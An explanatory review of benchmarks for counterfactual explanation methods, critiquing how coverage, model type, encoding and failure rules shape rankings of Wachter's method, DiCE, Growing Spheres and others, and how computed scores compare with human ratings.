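The benchmark compares Wachter's method, the prototype method, DiCE and Growing Spheres. Of these, only DiCE lets the user hold chosen features fixed. *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2017) introduced Growing Spheres, which generates points in all directions around the input until the prediction changes. It then reduces the number of features that differ from the input.

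Moreira and colleagues trained a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network on 80% of each dataset. They drew 20 inputs at random from the rest and ran each algorithm five times on each input, for a total of 100 runs for every combination of algorithm, model and dataset.

Wachter's method and Growing Spheres could not handle categorical features, so they ran only on the breast-cancer data (30 numerical features) and the diabetes data (eight). The benchmark compares only DiCE and the prototype method on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. It reports distance, sparsity, coverage and running time, but no separate score for validity.

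### Distances, and the searches that failed

These are the breast-cancer results for the decision tree:

| Algorithm | L1 distance | Features changed (of 30) | Coverage | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | **0.13** | **1.73** | **1.00** | 0.13 |
| DiCE | 0.94 | 2.43 | **1.00** | **0.03** |
| Prototype method | 9.83 | 29.60 | 0.25 | 24.72 |
| Wachter's method | 24.84 | 30.00 | 0.75 | 2.05 |

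Moreira and colleagues concluded that Growing Spheres is best on both distance and sparsity, noting that it optimises both. Their tables support this for distance but only partly for sparsity. With the neural network, Growing Spheres changed an average of 12.06 features on the breast-cancer data and 5.17 on the diabetes data, while DiCE changed only 2.46 and 1.66.

The distances are averages over only the counterfactuals that each algorithm found. A coverage of 0.25 means that the prototype method failed in 75 of its 100 runs, and those failures do not affect its average distance of 9.83. That average also probably describes only five patients. Every coverage figure in the benchmark is a multiple of 0.05, as expected if a method found a counterfactual for each of the 20 inputs either in all five runs or in none. The sparsity score of 29.60 fits this too, since it is exactly 148 changed features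 divided by five patients. For COMPAS with the neural network, the prototype method had a coverage of 0.10, so its scores probably describe two people.

Coverage itself is imprecise with so few inputs. Five successes out of 20 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 49%.

Low coverage undermines some of the comparisons more than others. The paper doesn't make clear whether all four algorithms explained the same 20 patients, but if they did, DiCE's distances add up to 20 × 0.94 = 18.8. Even if all of that distance came from the five patients for whom the prototype method succeeded, DiCE would still be closer on average for those five, at 3.76 against the prototype method's 9.83.

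The prototype method's lead over Wachter's method might not hold on the patients they share. The distances for the 15 patients in Wachter's results add up to about 373. If the prototype method's five patients are among those 15, Wachter's method could have averaged 8 on them and about 33 on the other ten. It would then have a smaller average distance than the prototype method on those five patients, although its published average is 2.5 times as large.

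The Adult results for the decision tree have the same problem. DiCE has a much lower L1 distance than the prototype method (1.95 against 12.88) but a higher distance after scaling by median absolute deviation (5.49 against 2.88). This reversal may come from the distance formulas themselves. But the prototype method again covered only a quarter of the inputs, and it may have missed the people for whom DiCE needed large scaled changes.

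*A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021) gives an example of how coverage can distort an average. One version of its baseline had a higher mean relative distance than another, which the paper attributes to that version's much higher coverage bringing far more counterfactuals into the calculation. A reader who looked only at distance would have judged the version with better coverage to be worse.

One remedy is to compare each pair of algorithms only on inputs where both succeed, and to report coverage next to the result. Another is to count failures in the score. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, did this in a benchmark of whether counterfactuals still work after the model changes:

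end-to-end robustness = coverage × validity × robustness of the valid counterfactuals

On a wine-quality dataset, the valid counterfactuals from ROAR-LIME remained valid under 93.1% of the model changes. But only 72.8% of its counterfactuals were valid initially, so its end-to-end score was 67.8%, below that of a simple nearest-neighbour baseline. An end-to-end robustness score can count a missing counterfactual as zero because it helps nobody. But a missing counterfactual has no distance, so including failures in a distance score would require inventing a penalty, and the size of that penalty could decide the ranking.

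### What the decision paths revealed

Moreira and colleagues also examined individual counterfactuals. They used the decision tree because anyone can follow its predictions step by step. They compared an input's path through the tree with the path of each counterfactual and looked for places where the two diverged on a feature that a person can't change, such as age or race.

Their main example is a 34-year-old woman for whom the tree predicted diabetes. Three of the algorithms suggested these changes to reverse the prediction:

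| Algorithm | Changes |
|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | Age from 34 to 39 |
| DiCE | Skin thickness from 33 to 9.9 |
| Wachter's method | Age from 34 to 81, body mass index from 34 to 67, pregnancies from 7 to 17 |

Growing Spheres, which scored best on distance, thus produced a counterfactual in which she was five years older. This counterfactual followed her original path through the tree until the seventh level. DiCE's left her path at the fifth level because the researchers had configured it not to change age or pregnancies. Wachter's method and the prototype method tended to take the first split that led to the desired prediction, even if that required large changes to the features.

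Moreira and colleagues use this pattern to explain why Wachter's method did badly on distance, which it is designed to minimise. They say it found the closest branch of the tree, which may not require the smallest change in the patient's features. But the formula it minimises measures changes in features, not branches. An age of 39 is closer to 34 than 81 is under any scaling, and the change to 39 needed no extra pregnancies, so the search missed a much better solution. The method's last place is evidence that this implementation searched poorly, and only weak evidence against minimising distance as a goal.

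The example more strongly supports their main conclusion, that distance and sparsity can't show whether a counterfactual makes sense. A distance adds up the changes regardless of which features changed. Adding five years to someone's age gets the same distance as an equally large scaled drop in blood sugar, and the same sparsity, because each changes one feature. Ranking by distance may even penalise DiCE for respecting the constraints. If age is fixed, the search may have to make a larger change to another feature, and Moreira and colleagues suggest this as one reason DiCE came second.

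Moreira and colleagues go too far when they write that the quantitative approach alone gives no insight into unrealistic counterfactuals. A program can count how often an algorithm changes a forbidden feature, as Stępka and colleagues did in their multi-criteria study, and this check would have caught both changes of age. It would not have flagged DiCE's suggestion, though, which is hardly good advice either. Moreira and colleagues defend that suggestion because skin thickness correlates with insulin resistance, a possible indicator of diabetes. But changing an indicator doesn't necessarily change the disease, and the patient has no obvious way to reduce the measurement by 70%. Leaving immutable features alone is therefore only a minimum requirement, much like validity.

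Moreira and colleagues also call the Growing Spheres counterfactual "erroneous", which is true only if it is meant as advice. It may still describe the tree correctly, and it exposes a strange rule by which being older counts in this patient's favour.

Work on images supports the warning about distance. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) found that most metrics worked as intended on simple datasets, but some failed to distinguish good counterfactuals from bad ones on more complex data. Metrics gave high scores to tiny changes like those in adversarial examples. The paper proposes two metrics that are less prone to such errors, but still recommends combining several.

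### Does the type of model matter?

Moreira and colleagues found "no significant impact" of the type of model on the quality of the counterfactuals. They based this on a comparison of distances. These are the L1 distances for the breast-cancer data:

| Algorithm | Decision tree | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | 0.13 | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| DiCE | 0.94 | 3.13 | 1.35 |
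| Prototype method | 9.83 | 9.83 | 9.83 |
| Wachter's method | 24.84 | 24.84 | 24.84 |

The prototype method and Wachter's method each have the same distance, sparsity and coverage scores for all three models, and only their running times differ. The paper does not comment on this. The averages don't show whether each algorithm returned the same counterfactuals for all three models or, if it did, whether those counterfactuals were valid for each model. Someone would have to run the individual counterfactuals through the three models to find out. Until then, these results are poor evidence that the type of model doesn't matter.

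On the diabetes data, the distances for the same two algorithms do vary slightly, from 2.49 to 2.60 for the prototype method and from 5.09 to 5.79 for Wachter's method.

The results for the other two algorithms suggest the opposite. For Growing Spheres, the breast-cancer distance is eight times as large with the neural network as with the decision tree, and the diabetes distance rises from 0.04 to 0.31. DiCE's breast-cancer distance more than triples between the decision tree and the random forest. Shortly before the claim about model type, Moreira and colleagues also wrote that decision trees "promote the best" counterfactuals, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

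The design also makes it hard to attribute these differences to the type of model with much confidence. Moreira and colleagues report one model of each type per dataset, so a difference might come from that particular tree or network. The models were also less evenly matched than intended. On German Credit, the random forest was 79% accurate and the decision tree 68%. The tree did slightly worse than giving every applicant the more common label, which covers 70% of the dataset. DiCE found closer counterfactuals for this tree than for the forest, but that is weak evidence of how it would do on an accurate one.

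Even if the distances were equal, the choice of model could still matter, because two models can require changes of the same size in different features. That would explain why most of the German Credit counterfactuals that Bordt and colleagues generated for one model failed on another. Kostrzewa and Zięba found that counterfactuals can fail to transfer even between networks of the same type. On breast-cancer data, an average of only 11% remained valid when the network was retrained from a different random starting point, even though the method that generated them was designed to keep them valid under small changes to the network's parameters. Furman and colleagues call counterfactuals "inherently model-dependent" and fix the models in their benchmark for that reason.

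The claim that the type of model has no impact became weaker across versions of the paper. The March 2022 abstract reported no impact. The September text has "no significant impact" in one paragraph and "little impact" in the next, and the 2024 abstract has "little impact". The 2024 version uses 25 datasets, which improves on the earlier comparison, where the four algorithms were all tested on only two.

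Whether an impact is "little" depends on what one compares it with. On the breast-cancer data, the eightfold rise for Growing Spheres is small next to the roughly 190-fold gap between Growing Spheres and Wachter's method for the decision tree. But someone choosing between Growing Spheres and DiCE would find that their distances differ sevenfold with the tree and by only 30% with the neural network.

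## Do counterfactual benchmarks agree with one another?

Several teams have compared counterfactual algorithms on shared data and models, and they generally conclude that no algorithm is best at everything. This agreement isn't very informative, because a single winner would be surprising when the algorithms are designed for different goals and the metrics conflict. Agreement on a specific algorithm is harder to reach. Benchmarks sometimes reach it, but the published verdicts conflict on two of the four algorithms that Moreira and colleagues tested.

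### What each benchmark fixed

*A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data* (Mazzine and Martens, 2021) compares ten algorithms on 22 public datasets using nine metrics. Mazzine and Martens trained a small neural network for each dataset and explained up to 100 test cases from every class, 3,925 in total. They ran every algorithm on the same networks and cases, with its default settings.

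A month later, Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) released *CARLA*, a Python library with 11 methods, three datasets and two kinds of model. They measured distance and sparsity, and counted redundant changes, meaning those that can be undone one at a time without losing the desired prediction.

More benchmarks followed. Guidotti's *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them* (2022) reviewed the literature and tested methods for minimality, actionability, stability, diversity, discriminative power and running time, and found none that could guarantee all of these properties. *counterfactuals* (2023) introduced a library for the R programming language, with its own benchmark. RobustX, a 2025 library, offers standard tests of whether counterfactuals survive changes to the model or the data. Furman and colleagues, whose own benchmark, CEL, came out in July 2026, consider RobustX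 valuable but narrow.

The three benchmarks with the most detailed protocols differ in almost every part:

| | Mazzine and Martens | Pawelczyk and colleagues | Furman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| Datasets | 22 | 3 | 18 |
| Models | Neural network | Neural network, logistic regression | Neural network, logistic or linear regression |
| Categorical features | One column per category | Reduced to two values | Original encoding |
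| Data with several classes | Largest class against the rest | None used | One chosen pair of classes |

Datasets with the same name can differ between benchmarks. Adult has 48,842 rows in the first benchmark, 45,222 in the second and 32,561 in the third. Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about borrowers in financial distress, has 150,000 rows in CARLA, with 93% in one class, but 16,714 rows in CEL, split evenly between the classes. A model trained on the balanced version will probably separate good borrowers from bad ones differently, which changes how much a refused applicant's features must change to get approval. The "diabetes" data that Moreira and colleagues used has eight features and a yes/no outcome, while CEL's has ten features and a numerical outcome.

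### How the rule for failures chose a winner

Mazzine and Martens first accepted any counterfactual that changed the prediction. By this standard, Growing Spheres ranked best on all three distance measures, which agrees with what Moreira and colleagues found. Its average straight-line distance was 0.75. CADEX, which adapts a technique for making adversarial examples, came second with an average of 4.3.

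They then required the counterfactuals to be realistic. Numerical values had to stay within the range seen in the data, and each categorical feature had to have exactly one value. A few datasets had extra rules. In the breast-cancer data, for example, the area of a cell nucleus had to match its radius.

Growing Spheres lost 77% of its counterfactuals under these rules. It treats the columns for a categorical feature as ordinary numbers, so it can produce a counterfactual in which someone is partly married and partly divorced. CADEX lost only 27% and ranked first overall for coverage, sparsity and all three distances.

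But CADEX's realistic counterfactuals were farther away on average than those of the algorithm ranked second (4.54 versus 1.5). CADEX ranked first because Mazzine and Martens put an algorithm last in every case where it finds nothing acceptable. If only CADEX succeeds for an applicant, it ranks first on distance however far away its counterfactual is. This must have happened often on datasets with both numerical and categorical features, where CADEX succeeded in 597 of 1,000 cases and the runner-up in only 114.

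The average distances that Moreira and colleagues reported have the opposite bias because they leave out failed searches. Both approaches are defensible, but "best on distance" means something different in each paper.

CADEX's lead also depended on the type of data. When counterfactuals had to be realistic, it did not lead on coverage, sparsity or any of the distance measures for purely numerical datasets. Mazzine and Martens therefore suggest using a decision tree to choose an algorithm based on the dataset, the model and the case to be explained.

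### What CEL found

CEL has the most tightly controlled protocol of the three. Furman and colleagues scale every numerical feature to between 0 and 1 and use five-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into five parts and testing on each in turn after training on the other four. Ten of the 14 methods explain individual predictions, and the other four look for changes that work for a whole population or for subgroups.

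Their main comparison covers seven of the ten individual methods on seven classification datasets:

| Criterion | Best | Notable weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Most methods perfect, including PPCEF and CCHVAE | CADEX moderate on mixed data |
| Distance | CADEX | SACE much farther away |
| Features changed | DiCE, then the prototype method | – |
| Estimated density | PPCEF and CCHVAE | DiCE and CADEX lower |
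| Average time | CCHVAE, 11.7 seconds | Prototype method, 474.4 seconds |

CCHVAE searches with a generative model trained on the data, and SACE builds counterfactuals from real past cases. Furman and colleagues conclude that no method dominates and that users should choose according to their application. They also say SACE stays closest to real data, although PPCEF and CCHVAE score best on estimated density. They may be referring to their outlier measure, in which case two plausibility metrics in the same benchmark favour different methods.

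Finding one change that works for everybody was much harder. AReS, which looks for general rules, had a validity of only 0.17 on Adult. GLANCE achieved high validity by finding separate changes for subgroups. T-CREx, the other subgroup method, found closer and more plausible counterfactuals than GLANCE but rarely succeeded, so its good averages may partly reflect easy cases.

The regression results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Furman and colleagues write that Wachter's method "dominates across all metrics", but they compared it only with CEARM. Wachter's method was clearly better on speed and estimated density, but the two methods had similar errors of about 0.1. The task was to raise a predicted value by 20% of its range. The targets run from 0 to 1, so if the errors are on that scale, both methods missed by about half of the requested increase.

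### Opposite verdicts on the same algorithms

The benchmarks agree fairly well that DiCE changes few features. It did so for the neural networks in Moreira and colleagues' benchmark, was among the sparsest methods in CARLA, and was the sparsest in CEL's main comparison. Mazzine and Martens found sparser algorithms, but the other three benchmarks did not include them.

There is no such agreement about the prototype method and Wachter's method:

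| Study and data | Prototype method | Wachter's method |
|---|---|---|
| Moreira and colleagues, breast cancer | Changed 99% of features | Most distant of four |
| Furman and colleagues, several tables | Among the sparsest | Close |
| Stępka and colleagues, FICO lending data | Closest of nine | Found counterfactuals for only 49% of cases |
| Kareem and colleagues, handwritten digits | Most distant of five | Closest of five |
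| Kareem and colleagues, CIFAR-10 photographs | Most distant of five | Second most distant |

Mazzine and Martens also tested what appears to be the prototype method, under the name ALIBIC. When the version that works without the network's gradients found a realistic counterfactual, it changed 35% of features on average, far fewer than the 99% changed in the breast-cancer data.

Some of these verdicts have little evidence behind them. The 99% figure probably describes only five patients. CEL gives its verdict on Wachter's method for classification in its conclusion, but omits the method from its main comparison of individual explanations and reports the full results in a supplement.

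At least six differences between the two benchmarks could explain the conflict, and researchers have tested some of them more directly than others.

**Data.** CEL has no breast-cancer dataset, so the two papers never measured the prototype method's sparsity on the same patients. The image results show how much the data can matter. The search based on Wachter's method had an average straight-line distance of 5.42 on handwritten digits, about a third of the distance for the three methods that use an image generator. On photographs, its distance was 32.12, about twice theirs. Kareem and colleagues used the same program both times, but the networks also differed.

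**Models.** Wachter's method normally follows the model's gradient, but the output of a decision tree or random forest changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) therefore estimated slopes for a random forest by comparing its output at nearby inputs. The resulting counterfactuals changed nearly all the features. CEL leaves out trees and forests, which might explain why Wachter's method does better in CEL. But Moreira and colleagues reported the same poor distance for their neural network as for their tree and forest, so the lack of a gradient can't be the whole explanation.

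Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the effect of the model more directly. On the Adult dataset, Wachter's method succeeded for every applicant with logistic regression. With the neural network, it succeeded for only half of them and took about 16 seconds instead of 0.03. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, it always succeeded with both models.

The choice of model also reversed a ranking. One of their measures is the share of a counterfactual's five nearest neighbours in the data that receive the same prediction as the counterfactual:

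| Method, on Adult | Neural network | Logistic regression | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | **0.82** | 0.33 | **0.58** |
| REVISE | 0.20 | **0.62** | 0.41 |

This is evidence against Moreira and colleagues' claim that the type of model has little impact, though it covers only one measure and different algorithms from theirs. Furman and colleagues average CEL's main results over a neural network and logistic regression, and the last column shows how such an average can hide a reversal.

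**Implementation.** "Wachter's method" refers to several programs that minimise different distances. Wachter and colleagues preferred to penalise absolute changes, while the version for random forests penalises squared ones. Suppose a total increase of 6 units across two equally useful features would change the model's prediction. The squared penalty is 36 for changing one feature by 6 and 18 for changing both by 3. The absolute penalty is 6 either way. A squared penalty therefore favours small changes to many features, which would make the counterfactuals less sparse.

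Moreira and colleagues gave each category its own column, while CEL keeps the original encoding. Mazzine and Martens's results suggest that such columns matter, since the algorithms that ignored the rules for these columns did badly when counterfactuals had to be realistic. But encoding can't explain why the prototype method changed almost all the breast-cancer features, because those features are all numerical.

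Mazzine and Martens suspected that default settings caused some of the failures in their benchmark, but did not tune the algorithms to check. The threshold for counting a feature as changed could also matter, because gradient searches easily leave tiny changes. If a search raises an applicant's income by 6,000 and her savings by one cent, an exact comparison counts two changes, while a program that rounds to the nearest unit counts one.

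Mazzine and Martens showed that how a benchmark treats failures can determine which method ranks first. CEL's abstract lists coverage among its metrics, but its main results report validity, the share of generated counterfactuals that work. A method that returns nothing for difficult applicants could still have perfect validity.

These tests show that the data, the model and the rule for failures can each change a benchmark's conclusion, but not which of them caused this conflict, because no benchmark ran both sets of programs on the same models and patients.

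### When there is more than one outcome to ask for

A refused applicant wants only one other outcome, but an image of a 4 could become any of nine other digits. Many evaluations choose one target. Kareem and colleagues tried all of them for 100 images per network, and compared two ways of counting success on handwritten digits:

| Algorithm | Share of targets reached | Share of images with at least one target reached |
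|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | **69%** | 99% |
| Prototype method | 67% | **100%** |
| Min-Edit | 62% | 98% |
| Search based on Wachter's method | 61% | 77% |
| PIECE | 27% | 79% |

PIECE looks very poor on the first count and moderately successful on the second. The search based on Wachter's method is close to the leaders on the first count but last on the second. It evidently reached most targets for some images and none for others.

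Some targets were much easier than others. PIECE turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts, but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. The direction also mattered, as PIECE turned a 9 into a 4 in only 33% of attempts. An evaluator who tested a single pair could therefore report almost any success rate between 9% and 57%. CEL includes a dataset of handwritten digits but reduces it to one pair of classes, so its results don't show this variation. Mazzine and Martens merged all classes except the largest into one, which also avoided the problem.

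According to Kareem and colleagues, an algorithm may fail to reach its target because it runs out of time, its settings confine the search too tightly, or its code contains a bug. When they excluded attempts that ran out of time, PIECE's success rate for turning a 4 into a 9 rose from 57% to 78%. Its rate for turning a 7 into a 6 rose only to 17%, so more time would probably not have solved most of those cases. For PIECE and the two Min-Edit methods, the quantity the search was meant to reduce sometimes kept growing, a sign that the search was stuck.

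The distinction matters for a benchmark because each reason needs a different response. A longer time limit would help a slow algorithm, and better settings might free one that is stuck. A failure caused by a bug isn't evidence about the method itself. If the benchmark reports only a success rate, readers can't tell these cases apart.

Some algorithms worked only with Keras and others only with PyTorch, two popular packages for building neural networks, so Kareem and colleagues trained most of the networks once in each. Two algorithms compared on nominally the same network could therefore be explaining different models. The two versions of a network usually had similar accuracy, but for one network on the photographs they differed by about five percentage points.

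For one network they instead converted a single set of learned weights into both formats. The search based on Wachter's method failed on almost every image with that network, which didn't happen with any other. This may explain some of the method's low success rate. Someone who had tested only that network might have concluded that the method doesn't work.

### Counterfactuals for recommendations

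The same problems arise outside tables and images, as in recommender systems, which suggest films or products based on people's past choices. Here, a counterfactual explanation identifies past choices without which the system would not have made a suggestion. An explanation might read "we would not have recommended this film if you hadn't watched those two".

*From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 explanation methods on six recommender systems and three datasets. Earlier papers had used different data, systems, metrics and forms of explanation. Some methods return a set of the user's past choices to remove, while others give every past choice an importance score.

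The importance scores are essentially feature attributions, and the benchmark includes versions of LIME and SHAP. Nguyen and colleagues evaluate the scores by removing a user's past choices in order of importance and recording how long the recommended item stays on the list. This is a deletion test, so the unresolved design decisions in fidelity metrics directly affect this part of a counterfactual benchmark. One of those decisions is easier here, because setting a past choice to zero describes a user who never made it.

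Some of the original claims held up. LXR, which learns to score past choices, had been reported as highly effective, and it came first on all three datasets in the test that removes the most important choices first. The recommender in those tests used matrix factorisation, a classic technique that represents users and items as short lists of numbers. But when Nguyen and colleagues switched to DiffRec, a newer kind of recommender, on the Amazon data, LIME beat LXR by a large margin.

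Other methods did not carry over to larger datasets. The table shows how often each of five methods pushed a recommended item out of the top three, and how many recorded choices it changed on average to do so. The recommender, LightGCN, represents users and items as a network, so these methods may also change other users' recorded choices.

| Method | Success, Amazon | Changes, Amazon | Success, MovieLens | Changes, MovieLens |
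|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREASE | **85%** | 5 | 19% | 33 |
| CLEAR | 63% | 9 | Out of memory | – |
| C2Explainer | 61% | 157 | **98%** | 222,185 |
| UNR-Explainer | 58% | 2 | 19% | **1** |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 45% | **1** | 37% | 5 |

GREASE was designed for recommender systems and clearly led on the Amazon data, which has about 7,000 recorded choices. On MovieLens, which has about 575,000, its success rate fell to 19%. C2Explainer nearly always succeeded on MovieLens, but only by changing the equivalent of 39% of the dataset's choices. The average user has made about 95 choices, so nearly all of those changes involve other people's choices, and nobody could learn much from such an explanation.

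Nguyen and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise its effectiveness, without penalising the number of changes. This is fairer than using default settings if effectiveness matters most, but it may have favoured large changes in methods that can become more effective by making them.

The trade-off between success and sparsity was common but not universal. On Amazon, UNR-Explainer succeeded 58% of the time, against 54% for a method called CF², and needed about two changes instead of 25. This comparison is more informative than the general finding that no method wins overall, because it gives a reason to prefer one method on both criteria.

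The unit of evaluation also affected the rankings. Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether each method could displace the whole list of recommendations with one set of changes. Most methods kept a similar position, but CLEAR fell from second place to last on the top-three list for Amazon. CLEAR ran out of memory on the two larger datasets, so they couldn't check whether the same thing happens there. An average over datasets would therefore compare CLEAR's results on the smallest dataset with other methods' results on all three.

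### Why no library has become the standard

Mazzine and Martens intended their framework to be a "gold standard", and Pawelczyk and colleagues presented CARLA as a standard platform. Yet new libraries kept appearing with their own datasets and measures. Furman and colleagues describe CARLA as one of the most widely adopted libraries, so a lack of users doesn't seem to be the main problem. They object that CARLA doesn't fully standardize the models, preprocessing and constraints, so two teams can use the same library and still run different experiments.

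CARLA's flexibility was meant to let researchers bring their own models and practitioners test their own problems. A library that fixed every setting would make results easier to compare but would be less useful to a bank that wants to know which method suits its own credit model. One solution is to offer both a fixed set of experiments for publications and a flexible mode for other uses. CEL has moved in this direction by combining a fixed benchmark with configuration files that users can edit.

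Maintaining a library is also difficult because its builders depend on other people's code. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that many research repositories contained little more than installation notes and commands to reproduce the original paper, and often lacked instructions for connecting a new dataset or model. Many methods also worked with only one software package. Library builders must adapt or rewrite each method, which can introduce differences from the original. CEL reimplements some methods, so its results may partly reflect the quality of the new code.

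Finally, the libraries' developers disagree about what a benchmark should measure. Mazzine and Martens left out actionability because ordinary datasets don't record how a person can change over time, and because they considered realistic values more basic. Pawelczyk and colleagues counted changes to features they had marked as fixed, such as age and sex. A researcher who works mainly on robustness might find neither benchmark sufficient and build another, as RobustX's developers did.

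The same thing could happen again with CEL, because it doesn't yet test robustness or fairness, which Furman and colleagues list as future work. A method can lead the benchmark even if its advice stops working when the bank retrains its model. The averages could also hide that one group of applicants gets much more demanding advice than another.

A more immediate gap is that CEL has no tree-based models, so it can't be used to check what Moreira and colleagues found for their decision trees and random forests. Its library contains a neural network designed to imitate an ensemble of decision trees, but the benchmark doesn't use it, and a gradient search that works on that network might still fail on a real random forest.

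Adding forests would also allow a stronger test of proximity. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) compares heuristic methods with OCEAN, which uses mathematical optimisation to find the best possible counterfactual for a forest. With a fixed distance measure and fixed constraints, the evaluator knows how close a counterfactual could have been. If an applicant's nearest counterfactual is at a distance of 0.5 and a method returns one at 2, the search missed a better solution. The usual comparison shows only which method came closer, and both may have searched badly. An exact solver can't show whether the distance measure is the right one, but it would help to separate a poor search from a poor objective, which the results for Wachter's method do not.

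CEL also includes no human evaluation of its counterfactuals. Its current scores for distance, sparsity and density all come from formulas, though Furman and colleagues suggest that future work let users influence the trade-offs.

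## Do the computed scores match people's judgements?

Scoring counterfactuals with formulas works only if the high-scoring ones are also the ones people find useful. Researchers long assumed this with little testing, and the studies that have since checked mostly found weak or inconsistent agreement between scores and people's judgements.

### How rarely researchers asked people

*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 counterfactual methods and reported that only 21% had undergone user testing. But in its detailed counts, 25 of the 100 papers that introduced a method tested it on people. The 21% seems to be those 25 as a share of all 117 papers in the survey. Only seven papers compared one method with another in a user study.

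They identified five deficits in the field:

- Researchers rarely tested their methods on people.
- They called counterfactuals plausible without checking whether people agreed.
- They assumed that changing fewer features is better, without evidence of how few is best.
- Only 22% of the methods came with results on coverage, and the definitions differed.
- Only 40% came with any comparative test, and some of those compared only variants of one algorithm.

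A counterfactual can be very close to the original and still make no sense as a suggestion, such as a house with 2.312 rooms instead of two. On sparsity, the few papers that specified a suitable number of changes gave figures ranging from one or two to between eight and 30. When Förster and colleagues tested this in 2020, people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much higher than those with one. The usual sparsity metric would rank those with one change highest.

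Keane and colleagues proposed experiments to find out which distance measure best matches people's sense of distance, how many changes people can follow, how they regard different kinds of features, and whether they notice unrealistic counterfactuals. They also proposed four measures for benchmarks: distance, the number of counterfactuals at each level of sparsity, coverage, and distance relative to the distance between similar real cases with different outcomes.

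They define coverage as the share of cases that get a *good* counterfactual. Suppose a method returns a counterfactual for all 100 applicants but changes more than two features for 60 of them. Its coverage is 100% as Moreira and colleagues measure it, but 40% if a good counterfactual may change at most two features. That limit would also reject the three-feature counterfactuals that people liked in the tests by Förster and colleagues.

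The 21% figure was already four years old when *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) cited it. By then researchers had proposed over 350 algorithms, according to *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025). The share with user tests could be quite different today.

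### Seven metrics and five questions

In March 2026, Liedeker and colleagues published a direct comparison of computed scores with people's ratings. They chose 85 of the prototype method's counterfactuals for mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, so that the sample covered the range of metric scores. They analysed answers from 167 people recruited online. Each person saw 12 counterfactuals and answered five questions about each one: whether the model's prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

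Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of answers. The answers to the five questions rose and fell together, so Liedeker and colleagues averaged them into one quality score.

Four of their seven metrics were sparsity, proximity, distance to the nearest training examples, and completeness, the share of SHAP importance on the changed features. The other three were:

- **Diversity**, which here measures how unrelated the features changed by a single counterfactual are. DiCE's version compares several counterfactuals with one another.
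- **Oracle score**, which multiplies two probabilities of the desired class, one from the explained model and one from a second model.
- **Trust score**, which divides the counterfactual's distance from the nearest examples of any other class by its distance from the nearest examples of its own predicted class. A counterfactual 2 units from approved borrowers and 6 units from refused ones scores 3.

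The table summarises the correlations with people's ratings:

| Data | Counterfactuals | Main correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | Sparsity, proximity, distance to training data and diversity: −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity | 30 | Diversity, trust score and completeness: 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | 25 | None significant |
| All three | 85 | Trust score: 0.307 |

The first two rows cover several of the rating questions, and the last covers overall quality. Across all 85 counterfactuals, the other six metrics had correlations with overall quality between −0.1 and 0.1. Even the trust score, with a correlation of 0.307, accounts for only about 9% of the variation in overall quality.

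Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes in the mushroom dataset but tended to prefer fuller explanations in the obesity dataset. Diversity correlated negatively with ratings in one dataset and positively in the other. Pooling the datasets can cancel out such opposite effects, so a metric with an overall correlation near zero may still be related to ratings within each dataset.

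It is less certain which way these preferences run than that they are inconsistent. On the answer scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and Liedeker and colleagues don't mention reversing it. Their average ratings seem to use the original scale, since understandability has the lowest average, at 1.87. If the correlations use it too, a positive correlation means that higher scores went with worse ratings. People would then have preferred more changes for mushrooms, and a higher trust score would have gone with lower perceived quality.

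### Predictions worse than guessing the average

Several metrics together might predict ratings better than any one alone. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible combinations of the seven metrics with five kinds of predictive model, and tested each model on counterfactuals that it had not learned from. They measured success with R²:

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the actual rating of counterfactual i, ŷᵢ is the predicted rating and ȳ is the average rating. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and predicting the average every time gives 0. A negative value means the predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

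Suppose three counterfactuals have ratings of 1.9, 2.1 and 2.3. Predicting the mean, 2.1, for all of them gives squared errors totalling 0.08. A model that predicts 2.3, 2.1 and 1.9 has squared errors totalling 0.32, so its R² is 1 − 0.32/0.08 = −3.

Linear regression had an average R² of −1.25, so its squared errors were on average 2.25 times as large as those from always predicting the mean. Random forests did best of the five models, but their average R² was still −0.47. They did somewhat better at predicting satisfaction for heart disease, where R² was positive for 95 of the 127 combinations and the highest was 0.33. That result is probably partly due to luck, since it is the best of 127 attempts on 25 counterfactuals.

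Adding metrics beyond the first three or four made the predictions worse. Liedeker and colleagues take this as a sign that the metrics don't complement one another, but the small samples could also explain it. For heart disease, each model learned from only about 20 counterfactuals at a time. A linear model with seven metrics has to estimate eight numbers from those 20 examples, so it can easily fit noise even if every metric contains some useful information.

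### How much the weak correlations prove

With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. Liedeker and colleagues argue that this is enough, because a metric with a correlation below 0.3 would be a poor substitute for asking people. That is reasonable, but a correlation of 0.4 could be useful, and the study might well have missed it within a single dataset.

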